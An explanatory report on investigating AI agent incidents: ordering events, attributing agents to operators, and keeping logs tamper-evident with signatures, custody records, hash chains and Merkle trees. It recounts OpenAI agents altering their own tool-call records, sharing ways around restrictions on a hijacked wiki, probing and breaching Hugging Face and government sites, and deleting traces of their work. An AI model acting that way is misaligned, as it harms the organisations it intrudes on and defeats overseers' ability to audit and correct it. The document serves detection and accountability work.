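Where clocks are too uncertain, investigators can often use cause and effect. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation called "happened before", which needs no clocks and follows from three rules:

- If two events take place in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
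- If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

With these rules, investigators can establish that firm C sent its reply before firm D's file changed. Firm C sent the reply before firm A received it, firm A received it before starting the script, and the script sent the file before firm D stored it. This order holds even though firms C and D never exchanged a message, and it would hold even if their clocks were hours apart.

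If no such chain connects two events in either direction, Lamport calls them concurrent. Neither can have caused the other, as long as the logs cover every route by which information could have travelled. In July, an investigator who did not know about the message board would have treated two agents' actions as concurrent even though one agent was following the other's advice.

METR could not determine from its recorded times whether any agents had altered their tool-call records before one agent posted a method for doing so on a message board, which others then copied. At least three agents seemed to have done so, but METR allows that its times for those alterations may be wrong. Its search dated one apparent alteration to before the message board existed. METR thinks that in this case the transcript was out of order, the time was badly wrong, or there was no alteration at all.

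An investigator could approach this question without clocks by using the order of events in the agent's transcript. An agent that read the post before using the method had the chance to copy it. If a complete transcript shows the agent using the method before any contact with the board, the agent probably worked it out alone or learned it through some other channel.

For the four-firm example, the merged timeline might look like this, assuming that firm C logged the trace number and that the script started four seconds after the request for rates:

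| Time in seconds | Log | Event | Link to what came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | Firm A | The harness sends the request for rates | |
| 0.150 ± 0.150 | Firm C | The request arrives | Certain: same trace and parent numbers |
| 0.400 | Firm A | The rates arrive | Certain: the result carries the tool call's identifier |
| 4.000 | Firm A | The script starts | Certain that the model had received the rates; probable that it used them |
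| Between 4.000 and 6.535 | Firm D | The upload replaces the old price list | Probable: same account, address and file hash |
| 6.535 | Firm A | The script reports success | Certain: same tool-call identifier |

The link to firm D is probable, not certain, because another of firm A's runs that morning could have uploaded an identical file from the same address. Investigators can mark the link as certain if firm B's records show that the address belonged only to this run's sandbox at the time of the upload.

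### Following causes backwards

A timeline shows the order of events. Investigators who start from damage, such as the missing file, also want to know which earlier events could have led to it. To find those events, they can draw a provenance graph, in which arrows show what could have affected what.

Samuel King and Peter Chen built an early tool for this, BackTracker, in 2003. It starts from something suspicious on a computer, such as an unfamiliar file, and works backwards through a log of the operating system's activity. It finds the program that wrote the file, then the files that program had read and the program that started it, and so on, ignoring anything that happened too late to have affected the file. The same method, applied to firm D's file, leads back through the upload, the script and the model's reply to the context behind that reply, which contained the employee's instruction,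 the exchange rates and the agent's stored notes.

The method works well for programs that run briefly and read a few files. But a program that runs for weeks may read thousands of files, any of which could have affected everything it wrote afterwards, so the graph connects almost everything to almost everything else. King and Chen reduced the problem by leaving out files that many programs touch in normal use.

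An agent's context has the same problem, because anything the model reads can influence every later reply while that text remains in the context. A run of 1,000 tool calls, each followed by a result, contains 499,500 pairs of a result and a later call it could have influenced (1,000 × 999 / 2). A message board adds more possible links, because each agent that reads a message can pass its influence on.

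Investigators can strengthen some links by looking for copied content. If firm C returned an exchange rate of 1.0837 and the script contains 1.0837, the rate almost certainly came from that result. They can weaken or confirm other links by removing an item from the context and rerunning the model. METR used a rougher method for the message board. It counted a read only if the agent did something with the message. It then had an AI model rate how much the message changed the agent's actions, on a scale from 1 to 5. In some charts it squared the scores, so one message with a score of 5 counted as much as 25 messages with a score of 1.

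The type of link between a run and the data in its transcript also matters. On the evening of 11 July, one of OpenAI's runs read four files containing output from Hugging Face's production machines. Other agents had taken this data and left it in a public dataset. OpenAI notes that this run did not access the production machines itself. An investigator who found the data in the run's transcript and ignored how it got there could have blamed the wrong agent for the break-in.

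### How METR linked messages to agents

METR had to find a message in the transcripts to establish who wrote it. For its random sample of 100 messages, which excluded shared files, AI agents searched every transcript for the action that created each one.

They found the exact tool call for 93 messages, so those links are certain on the three-grade scale. For six more, they found the agent or script that had probably written the message but not when, and those links are mostly probable. They found no author for one message.

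The six show how the link between a message and its author's transcript can break even when the transcripts are available. Some were posted after their author's transcript ended, including one from a background program that was still posting about three and a half hours later. Two came from one agent whose recent activity had disappeared when its container reset. That agent wrote in its reasoning trace that it did not remember sending messages it could see were its own.

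A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. In an earlier search of about 285 transcripts, METR identified the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and identified six.

METR then used unique identifiers in the messages to match writers with readers. For each context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once, an AI model picked out the five most important messages that the agent wrote and the ten most important that it read. This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, while the board held roughly 70,000 messages and files. Some were duplicates, but METR thinks that more were messages that agents had tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. Because transcripts include these failed attempts, investigators also need the board's copy of a message to show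 that others could read it.

On 13 July, 19 agents made their messages easier to link by publishing cryptographic keys on the board and signing what they posted. By the end of the day, METR could verify 429 signed messages. A valid signature shows that a message came from someone with the matching private key, which is much better evidence than a name that any agent could type. But investigators can link the signature to a particular run only if they find the transcript in which the agent created the key, and even then, the agent could have shared the key.

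### How METR rebuilt missing times

METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR it could not reconstruct all the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR therefore used moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by running a command that prints the date or getting a dated reply from a website. Many of the agents could see dated replies only because they had internet access OpenAI had not intended. For the early part of a run, METR sometimes used the time of the agent's first post on the board.

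METR assumed that every step between two known times took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:10 at step 250, step 220 would get a time of 10:04, because it is two fifths of the way through. The assumption fails when one step is much slower than the rest. If the first action after step 200 took eight minutes and the others shared the remaining two, the agent would have reached step 220 at about 10:08:47.

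METR measured the errors by removing known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The tests make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together, so most of the tests fell where the method works best.

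As a more independent check, OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions for METR. METR's times were correct to within a few seconds for the ten actions with known times, and to within a few minutes for the ten with estimated times. Twenty actions are too few to reveal rare errors, and METR still expects some of its times to be wrong by hours, mainly near the ends of transcripts and where known times are far apart.

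The method did well on at least one important event, the first release of data by a Hugging Face production machine. METR places it at around 04:40 on 11 July, within about two minutes of OpenAI's time. Times this accurate are enough to chart the agents' activity hour by hour, but they often cannot show which of two agents acted first when they acted only a minute apart.

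## Identifying an agent and its operator from outside

Most outsiders have much less evidence than METR, which had OpenAI's transcripts. An affected organization has its own logs, and an independent researcher has only the traces that agents left in public. In September 2026, researchers used such traces to uncover several incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

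Someone who writes that "OpenAI's agents did this" is making three claims:

- *An AI agent acted*, and not a person or an ordinary script.
- *A particular company's model acted*, so the agent's replies came from that developer's model.
- *A particular operator ran the agent*, and is therefore the party to contact and question.

In the four-firm example, firm D might correctly work out which developer's model had replaced its file. But firm A ran the agent, so firm D would be wrong to conclude that the developer did. Developer and operator are easy to confuse in the 2026 incidents because OpenAI was both. OpenAI also sells access to its models, however, so evidence that one of them acted does not show that OpenAI was running it.

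### Posts on a German wiki

After the Hugging Face intrusion, a group of researchers searched the open web for other agents. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), they asked a language model, Kimi K3, to suggest kinds of websites where agents might have left messages, then checked its suggestions. In late August, the search led them to DSEwiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

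*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, 4 September), by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, describes about 18,000 posts by agents. Around 17,000 were on DSEwiki and the rest on other sites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were working on timed web-research tasks, usually with five questions each, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

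The wiki happened to keep good records. The researchers used its edit history to rebuild most of the pages a moderator had deleted, but a few are lost because the wiki did not save edits of 64 characters or fewer. Its server also published visitors' addresses. The researchers released their data after removing personal information and almost all human activity, so others can check their work.

The posts are strong evidence that agents wrote them. About 13,000 edits came in the week after 16 June, an average of one every 47 seconds. One agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. A simple script could post that quickly, but it would not have noticed the deletion order and made such a page.

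The researchers had several reasons to link the agents to OpenAI. Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the agents used names that suggested a connection, such as OpenAIResearcher. SiliconANGLE reports that 98.5% of the edits came from addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the wiki. The edits stopped the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

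A calculation with invented figures shows how much each reason might add. Suppose an investigator starts by giving OpenAI a one in ten chance of being the operator, which is odds of 1 to 9:

| Evidence | How much likelier if OpenAI was the operator | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure addresses | 5 times | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Names that mention OpenAI | 10 times | 50 to 9 | 85% |
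| Visits from OpenAI, then a sudden stop | 50 times | 2,500 to 9 | 99.6% |

The final figure is too high if the pieces of evidence are not independent. A hoaxer who wanted to implicate OpenAI could have chosen both the names and the cloud provider. Because the server published its visitors' addresses, the hoaxer could also have seen OpenAI's staff visit and stopped then. Such an elaborate hoax was unlikely, but the public data could not exclude it.

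The researchers say they could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning traces, and did not know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's response and the search for more sites

Before publication, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, but said that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face. On 5 September, the day after publication, it acknowledged what it now called the "wiki incident." According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode earlier because it had treated it as misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend), which it normally described in research publications, and not as a security breach. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. In its statement,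 quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

Volunteers were already searching for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. By 10 September, one group had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were small. The volunteers had fairly good evidence that agents had acted, but they could not trace the activity on most of the sites to any company. These searches also became less reliable after 4 September, because anyone could then imitate the published names and phrases.

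Some traces were in places nobody had meant to use as evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a public page of visitor statistics at Vanderbilt University. It showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page, and the requests contained one person's access key and the agents' queries about FBI crime data.

### Requests preserved by scanners and archives

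Transluce, a research lab that studies AI oversight, searched the public reports of urlquery.net, a security service that opens links people submit and records what happens. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) released about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The scans included attempts in May and June to break into three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents seemed to be looking up ordinary facts rather than taking a hacking test.

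Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents by their targets, tactics and timing. Scans using one distinctive technique dropped off on the same day as the wiki posts. They did not link the University of New Mexico incident to the agents. OpenAI later confirmed all three incidents, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). As the operator, OpenAI could settle the New Mexico case, which the public evidence had left open.

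The Australian case also shows that finding no evidence of success in public data may not mean an agent failed. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the attempts had worked, but warned that private scans or other routes could have hidden a success. On the day they published, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to non-public government information (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*). Transluce thinks the two accounts probably overlap.

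A second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), used records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a failed hacking attempt. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Of those, 99.6% matched a question about school counsellors and race-related harassment in four states, which appears in Google's DeepSearchQA benchmark.

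This match is good evidence that the requests came from agents answering a test question. It is much weaker evidence of who operated the agents, since any company can download the benchmark. The tag points to OpenAI, but anyone could have added it. Cable and colleagues were more cautious about 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attacks. They did not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents.

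By then OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government sites in unexpected ways, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive said the company was extensively reviewing how its agents use the internet during training and evaluation. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that the agents had accessed some of the sites' data.

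### A 48-hour inquiry

Public records also allow outsiders to investigate quickly. A team from Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating activity from March to September, using archived requests, urlquery.net reports and the preserved wiki posts. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that agents had reached staging environments (versions of a website used for testing before release), including one belonging to the Australian institute. Some requests returned data, but as far as the team knew, all of it was already public.

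The team also found attempts to probe the websites of other organizations, including the International Energy Agency, the Mayo Clinic, and the US agencies CDC and SEC. In several cases the team could show that an agent had requested a sensitive file, but not that it had received it. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that agents had accessed sensitive data.

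Majid and colleagues began with reports that the agents were OpenAI's, so their findings are better evidence of what the agents tried to do than of who ran them. Investigators could answer more of the remaining questions using the Australian institute's own server logs.

### Scripts left in shortened links

A third investigation recovered material from the Hugging Face intrusion. On 11 September, the founders of a startup called Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of this, they found a dozen shortened links in a public scan. Each link held a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link. Joined together, the fragments formed a script that scanned Hugging Face's internal network. Another chain of links referred to OpenAI's internal Artifactory server.

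The founders and several other researchers then collected millions of links that the same service had created around the time of the attack. Within two weeks they had decoded more than 80,000 payloads (reassembled pieces of code and data). Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes payloads that show agents searching Hugging Face's Slack messages for information about their test, trying to delete traces of their work, and labelling servers and credentials "LOOT".

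The evidence linking these payloads to OpenAI is stronger than the names on the wiki. The code concerned the internal systems of two companies already known to be involved, and Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched ones from its own investigation. A hoaxer would have needed access to the same private details in July. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. It regarded the contents as duplicates of payloads it already had.

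The public version of the dataset omits credentials, personal information, details of Hugging Face's infrastructure and anything the researchers could not decode. Other investigators can therefore check much, but not all, of the analysis. A payload also shows only what an agent prepared or tried to run, not what it changed.

### How strong the evidence is, and how to fake it

The grades below are for each kind of evidence by itself:

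| Evidence | An AI agent acted | A given company's model acted | A given operator ran it | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description, such as names and tags | Weak to moderate | Weak | Weak | Type any name or add any tag |
| Fast work that adapts to events | Strong | None | None | Have people steer a script, at great effort |
| Task content | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Download a public benchmark and copy its questions |
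| A cloud provider's address | None | None | Weak | Rent a machine from the same provider |
| Visits from a company's own network, then a sudden stop | None | Weak | Moderate | Watch for the visits and stop on cue |
| Private details that match another party's records | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Steal the details or get them from an insider |
| The operator's confirmation | Strong | Strong if it is also the developer | Strong | Conceal or misread its own records |

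An agent's self-description can also be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. In late 2024, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek often identified itself as ChatGPT, possibly because its training data contained ChatGPT's replies. An agent that reads a message board may copy the naming style it finds there, whatever model it runs on.

Addresses can help investigators identify an operator, but they can also mislead them. The wiki agents sometimes connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's address, or through other cloud providers. Scanners and archives also hid the agents' addresses, as the screenshot service did in July.

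The table's column on models is the weakest. Neither the wiki posts nor the decoded payloads could show which of OpenAI's models was at work, and the researchers mostly inferred the developer from the operator. If firm A rented models from three companies, an outsider could not infer the developer this way.

An operator's confirmation is the best single piece of evidence, partly because companies have little reason to accept blame for somebody else's agent. But an operator that has said nothing may still be responsible. On 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki incident, and within three weeks it had confirmed several more.

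### Agent identifiers

All of this evidence survived by accident. Agents could instead identify themselves in a way that others can check. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type of aircraft. Anyone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up relevant information, including whom to contact if it malfunctions.

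In the example, an identifier for each run would let firm D distinguish between the forty runs that share firm A's account. It would also support the claim about the model if the linked information included a model name. But another agent can copy an identifier that is only text, just as it can copy a name on a wiki, so the operator needs to attach something that only it could have produced.

### Signed web requests

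A digital signature does this, because only the operator has the private key that produces it. HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF standardized in 2024, sets out how to sign parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a set of proposals for using such signatures to identify bots and agents. If firm A used it when requesting exchange rates, the process would be:

1. Firm A publishes its public key in a directory on its own web domain.
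2. Before the request leaves, firm A's harness or proxy signs selected parts of it, including the name of firm C's site and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. Firm C's server gets the public key from the directory and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a signed part, or the signature has expired, the check fails.

In simplified form, the added headers might be:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.firm-a.example"
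Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent");
  created=1794471243;expires=1794471303;keyid="firm-a-key-7";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k9Qz...==:
```

The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, so this signature is valid for 60 seconds. The quoted words in brackets list the signed parts: the site, the type of request, the path on the site and the address of firm A's directory. The signature does not cover the body of a request, such as an uploaded file, unless the sender also signs a hash of it.

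A valid signature is strong evidence that whoever controlled firm A's key sent the request. It does not show which model or run sent the request unless the signed parts include a run identifier. Investigators can check the signature a month later only if firm C saved the headers and a copy of the public key. Logs usually keep only the address, time and path, and firm A may have replaced the key in its directory by then.

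### Signed delegation

A signed request identifies the operator but not the person who gave the agent its task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding signed delegation to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems behind many "log in with" buttons. The agent would carry signed tokens that identify it and its user, and record what the user has allowed it to do.

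Firm A's employee might give the agent a token that allows it to add files to firm D's folder until noon. If firm D's server checked the token, it could refuse to replace an existing file. If it only logged the token, investigators would at least know that the employee had permitted the agent to add files but not to replace them. They still would not know what the employee had asked the agent to do, so they could not tell from the token whether the agent had misunderstood the task.

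When agents delegate to other agents, each could add a signed link to the chain that grants no more permissions than it has itself. An investigator could then follow the signatures back from the last agent to the employee. If any agent passed on work without a token, the chain would break.

### Adoption so far

Companies have begun to sign requests, but mainly for products they want websites to admit. OpenAI has signed requests from its ChatGPT agent, which browses the web for users, since the agent launched in July 2025. Cloudflare publishes a key directory for its URL Scanner, a service that inspects web pages, so that sites can verify the scanner's requests.

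Known Agents' *What is Cloudflare Radar URL Scanner?*, an entry in a separate directory of bots, states that the scanner has no published verification method and that its name in a log is only a clue. A site owner who relied on that entry would not know to check the scanner's signature. The entry's advice about names is sound for any bot that does not sign its requests.

Signatures also have limited value when one service acts for many users. Cloudflare distinguishes bots that their operators control directly from "intermediary" bots that end users can control. If Arquivo.pt had signed its requests to the US Department of Education, the signatures would have identified the archive but not the agents using it. Tracing the agents would require the archive to log who submitted each URL or to pass on a signature from each agent's operator.

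### Privacy, agents that do not comply and stolen keys

An identifier that stays the same across websites could let companies track the person behind an agent. One solution is to identify the operator publicly but give each run a different number at every site. Firm A could compute the number as *h(k, run, site)*, where *h* is a hash function designed for use with a secret key *k*. Firms C and D could not link the numbers they received, but firm A could recompute both during an investigation. However, firms C and D would need firm A's help to discover that they had dealt with the same run.

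This does not protect someone who runs an agent alone, because identifying the operator identifies the person. A hosting company could sign for many such users and reveal who they are only under agreed conditions. Investigators would then depend on the host's records.

Signatures may also fail to identify the agents investigators most need to identify, because a criminal can leave out the signature or register a new domain under a false name. Websites could restrict unsigned requests, but that would also block many harmless tools and people. This is less of a problem in incidents like those of 2026, in which a legitimate company lost control of its own agents, because the company's proxy can sign every outgoing request without the agent's cooperation.

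A moderator on the German wiki noticed the agents' posts on 2 June, 20 days before the main activity stopped. If OpenAI had signed the agents' requests and the wiki's server had saved the signatures, the moderator could have learned whom to contact. But a proxy that signed outgoing requests would have missed any that left by a route it did not control, such as Artifactory in the July intrusion.

A stolen key can produce more convincing false evidence than a false name, because an intruder who obtained firm A's key could make valid signatures that implicated firm A. Keeping the key in a separate signing service, where neither the agent nor its sandbox can read it, makes theft harder, and replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one works. Firm A can also log every signature the service makes. If firm C then presented a signature missing from that log, investigators would have reason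 to suspect theft once they had established that firm A had not deleted the entry.

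## Showing that evidence is complete and unaltered

Firm A could use its list of signatures to expose a stolen key only if nobody had deleted entries from the list. Similarly, any record in an investigation may be missing parts, may have been changed before or after investigators collected it, or may have been false from the start.

### Chain of custody

The custody record starts when someone collects the evidence. For a transcript, that person records which run it covers, the source system, the export tool, the time and their own name. Anyone who later copies, hands over or changes the file adds an entry naming the people involved and giving the reason.

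Under ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), the international standard for this work, each item of evidence needs a unique identifier and a record of who accessed it, when, where and why. If a change was unavoidable, the record must name the person responsible and justify the change. A second examiner should also get the same result by repeating the process. Investigators can meet this last requirement when they copy a transcript, even though they cannot make the agent repeat the run.

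Investigators verify a copy by comparing its hash with the hash of the original file, computed when the file was collected. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, so two different files have about a one in 10^77 chance of matching by accident. Older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 are unsuitable because researchers have deliberately produced different files with the same hash.

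A hash depends on the exact bytes of a file. If two tools export the same log entry with its fields in a different order, the hashes won't match, even though the information is the same. Investigators therefore need to keep the original export and note which tool produced it.

### Certified records in US courts

If firm D sued firm A in a US federal court, it would have to show that its storage log was what the firm said it was. It could call a technician as a witness, but since December 2017 the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a simpler method, written certification by a qualified person. For records generated by an electronic process or system, such as the storage log, Rule 902(13) requires the person to certify that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. The person must certify that a process of digital identification,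 usually a comparison of hashes, shows that the copy matches the original.

Under both rules, firm D has to give firm A reasonable written notice and let it inspect the record and the certificate, so that firm A has a fair opportunity to challenge them. The certificate settles only whether the record is authentic. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, notes that the other side can still object that certified information is unreliable.

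### Proposed Rule 707

An investigator may also want to present an AI system's conclusion, such as a model's finding that a particular agent wrote a message. If a human expert relies on that finding in court, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that the rules have a gap when the witness is not an expert. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

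Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to AI output presented without an expert. It is not in force and may never be. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* records that the version opened for public comment on 15 August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. A few saw no current problem that required the rule, but many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

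On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and revised the draft. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert, and makes the party offering the evidence notify the other side. In June the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

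The rule probably wouldn't cover a transcript offered only to show which commands an agent sent, because that is a record of events, not the kind of opinion an expert would give. It might cover a reasoning trace offered as proof of what the trace asserts, such as an agent's conclusion that a server was simulated. In its draft note, the committee suggests that courts consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Complete logs would make those questions much easier for an operator to answer.

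The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules is also preparing a rule on AI-made fakes, in case courts need one. A party claiming that an item is fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text as well as images and video, so it could apply to a forged transcript, and perhaps to a genuine one in which an agent had altered some entries.

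### From the operator to an outside investigator

The custody record for firm A's transcript of the price-list run might look like this, with invented details:

| Time (UTC) | Person | Action | Hash of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, 14:05 | Firm A's log administrator | Exports the transcript from the log store | 8f3c... |
| 19 November, 14:20 | The same administrator, with a witness | Copies it to an encrypted drive and seals the drive | 8f3c... |
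| 20 November, 09:30 | Outside investigator | Receives the drive, checks the seal and computes the hash again | 8f3c... |
| 20 November, 10:10 | Outside investigator | Makes a working copy and locks the drive away | 8f3c... |
| 23 November, 16:00 | Outside investigator | Removes another customer's name before sending a copy to firm D | 2b71... |

The first four hashes match, so the investigator's working copy is identical to the file the administrator exported. Removing the name produced a new file with a new hash. The investigator keeps both versions, and if firm D suspects that more than the name was removed, a neutral person can compare them.

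The agent ran on 12 November, but this record begins on 19 November, when the transcript was first hashed. Anyone with access to firm A's log store could have edited the transcript in between. The risk is greater with an agent like OpenClaw. Gruber and Hilgert found its transcripts in the user's home directory, where anyone who controls the account, possibly including the agent, can change them.

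METR read OpenAI's transcripts at OpenAI's offices and wrote much of its report elsewhere, without access to them. It began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and asked for more because it could not tell how complete they were. Over three visits, the total grew to about 1,300. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction, but it had only OpenAI's word for what had happened to the files before it received them.

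METR lost track of which agent wrote one passage of reasoning it quotes, and could not check because it was no longer at OpenAI's offices. Recording a run identifier and a hash beside each quotation would have prevented this. It would also let a later investigator with access to the transcripts confirm that each quotation is accurate.

### Hash chains

To protect a log before anyone collects it, the recorder can hash every entry as it writes it. Separate hashes would expose an edit but not a deletion, because an intruder could remove an entry together with its hash. A hash chain links the entries:

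h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry at position *i*, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash the recorder stores with that entry. The starting value h(0) is fixed. Each hash depends on its own entry and the previous hash, and therefore on every earlier entry in the log.

A toy hash function makes the effect visible. Treat each entry as a number, multiply the previous hash by 10, add the entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose that a log contains the entries 12, 45, 7 and 30, h(0) is 0, and someone changes 45 to 46:

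| Position | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 68 | 46 | 69 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 30 | 13 | 30 | 16 |

Changing the entry at position 2 changes its hash and both later ones. An investigator who knows the last hash should be 13 can tell something is wrong without a copy of the original log. With this toy function, anyone could easily find other entries that also give a final hash of 13, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256.

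A hash chain does not protect a log from an intruder who can rewrite all of it, because the intruder can change an entry and recompute every later hash so that the chain still looks consistent. Cutting off the last few entries is even easier, because no later hash depends on them. To detect either change, investigators need a copy of the latest hash, stored where the intruder could not reach it.

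### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the last hash in a chain, an investigator needs every later entry. A company may be unwilling to hand over thousands of entries about other customers. A Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof.

The recorder hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left, which is the root. For four entries:

```
P    = H(H(e1), H(e2))
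Q    = H(H(e3), H(e4))
root = H(P, Q)
```

To prove that e3 belongs to the log, the company supplies e3, H(e4) and P. The investigator hashes e3, combines the result with H(e4) to get Q, and then combines P with Q. If the result equals a root that the company published earlier, e3 was in the log when that root was published. The investigator doesn't need to read the other three entries. But a short entry can be guessed from its hash, so the recorder should add a random number to the entry before hashing it.

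Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes. A log of 17,600 entries, roughly the number of actions that Hugging Face recovered, has 8,800 hashes after one round and a single root after 15. In general, a log of *n* entries takes log₂(*n*) rounds, rounded up. The proof needs one supplied hash per round, so for this log it takes 15 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 480 bytes. Even for the more than seven billion logs that OpenAI cited, a proof would take only 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes.

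Proof that an entry was in a company's log does not show that the company has disclosed everything relevant. Firm A could prove this for a harmless entry and hold back the next one. But if the entries are numbered consecutively, firm D can see that entry 4,113 is missing from what it received and ask for it.

### Who should hold the latest hash

The operator needs to give the latest hash or root to someone it does not control, and to do so soon after the recorder writes the entries. The hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing readable about the log, so the operator could safely give it even to a competitor. *Agent Flight Recorder* compares several possible holders, and a business partner would be another:

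| Holder | What an outside checker has to trust | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own write-once storage | The operator | Internal audits |
| A business partner | That the partner kept the hash and is not cooperating with the operator | Two firms that regularly work together |
| A timestamping service or public transparency log | The body that runs it | Parties that agreed on that body beforehand |
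| A public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps working | Disputes between strangers |

Firm A could sign its latest hash and send it to firm D every minute. If firm A later altered older entries, firm D could produce a signed hash that no longer matched the log, and firm A could not plausibly deny having sent it. Firm A could also use the hashes to prove that it had not rewritten its log after firm D complained.

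METR saw agents try to delete or change messages on their board. It never saw an attempt succeed, but it had no transcripts from the days just before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. If a daily list of the stored entries' hashes had been kept elsewhere, investigators could have checked whether messages from 11 July had changed by the 20th.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines these methods in one design, with a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. For each action, the recorder saves eight groups of information: the proposed tool call, the verdicts of any automatic checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources in the agent's context, the software versions, and any delegation from another agent. It leaves out reasoning traces, partly because developers may forbid operators to log them. It writes the fields of every entry in a fixed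 order, so that the same entry always has the same hash.

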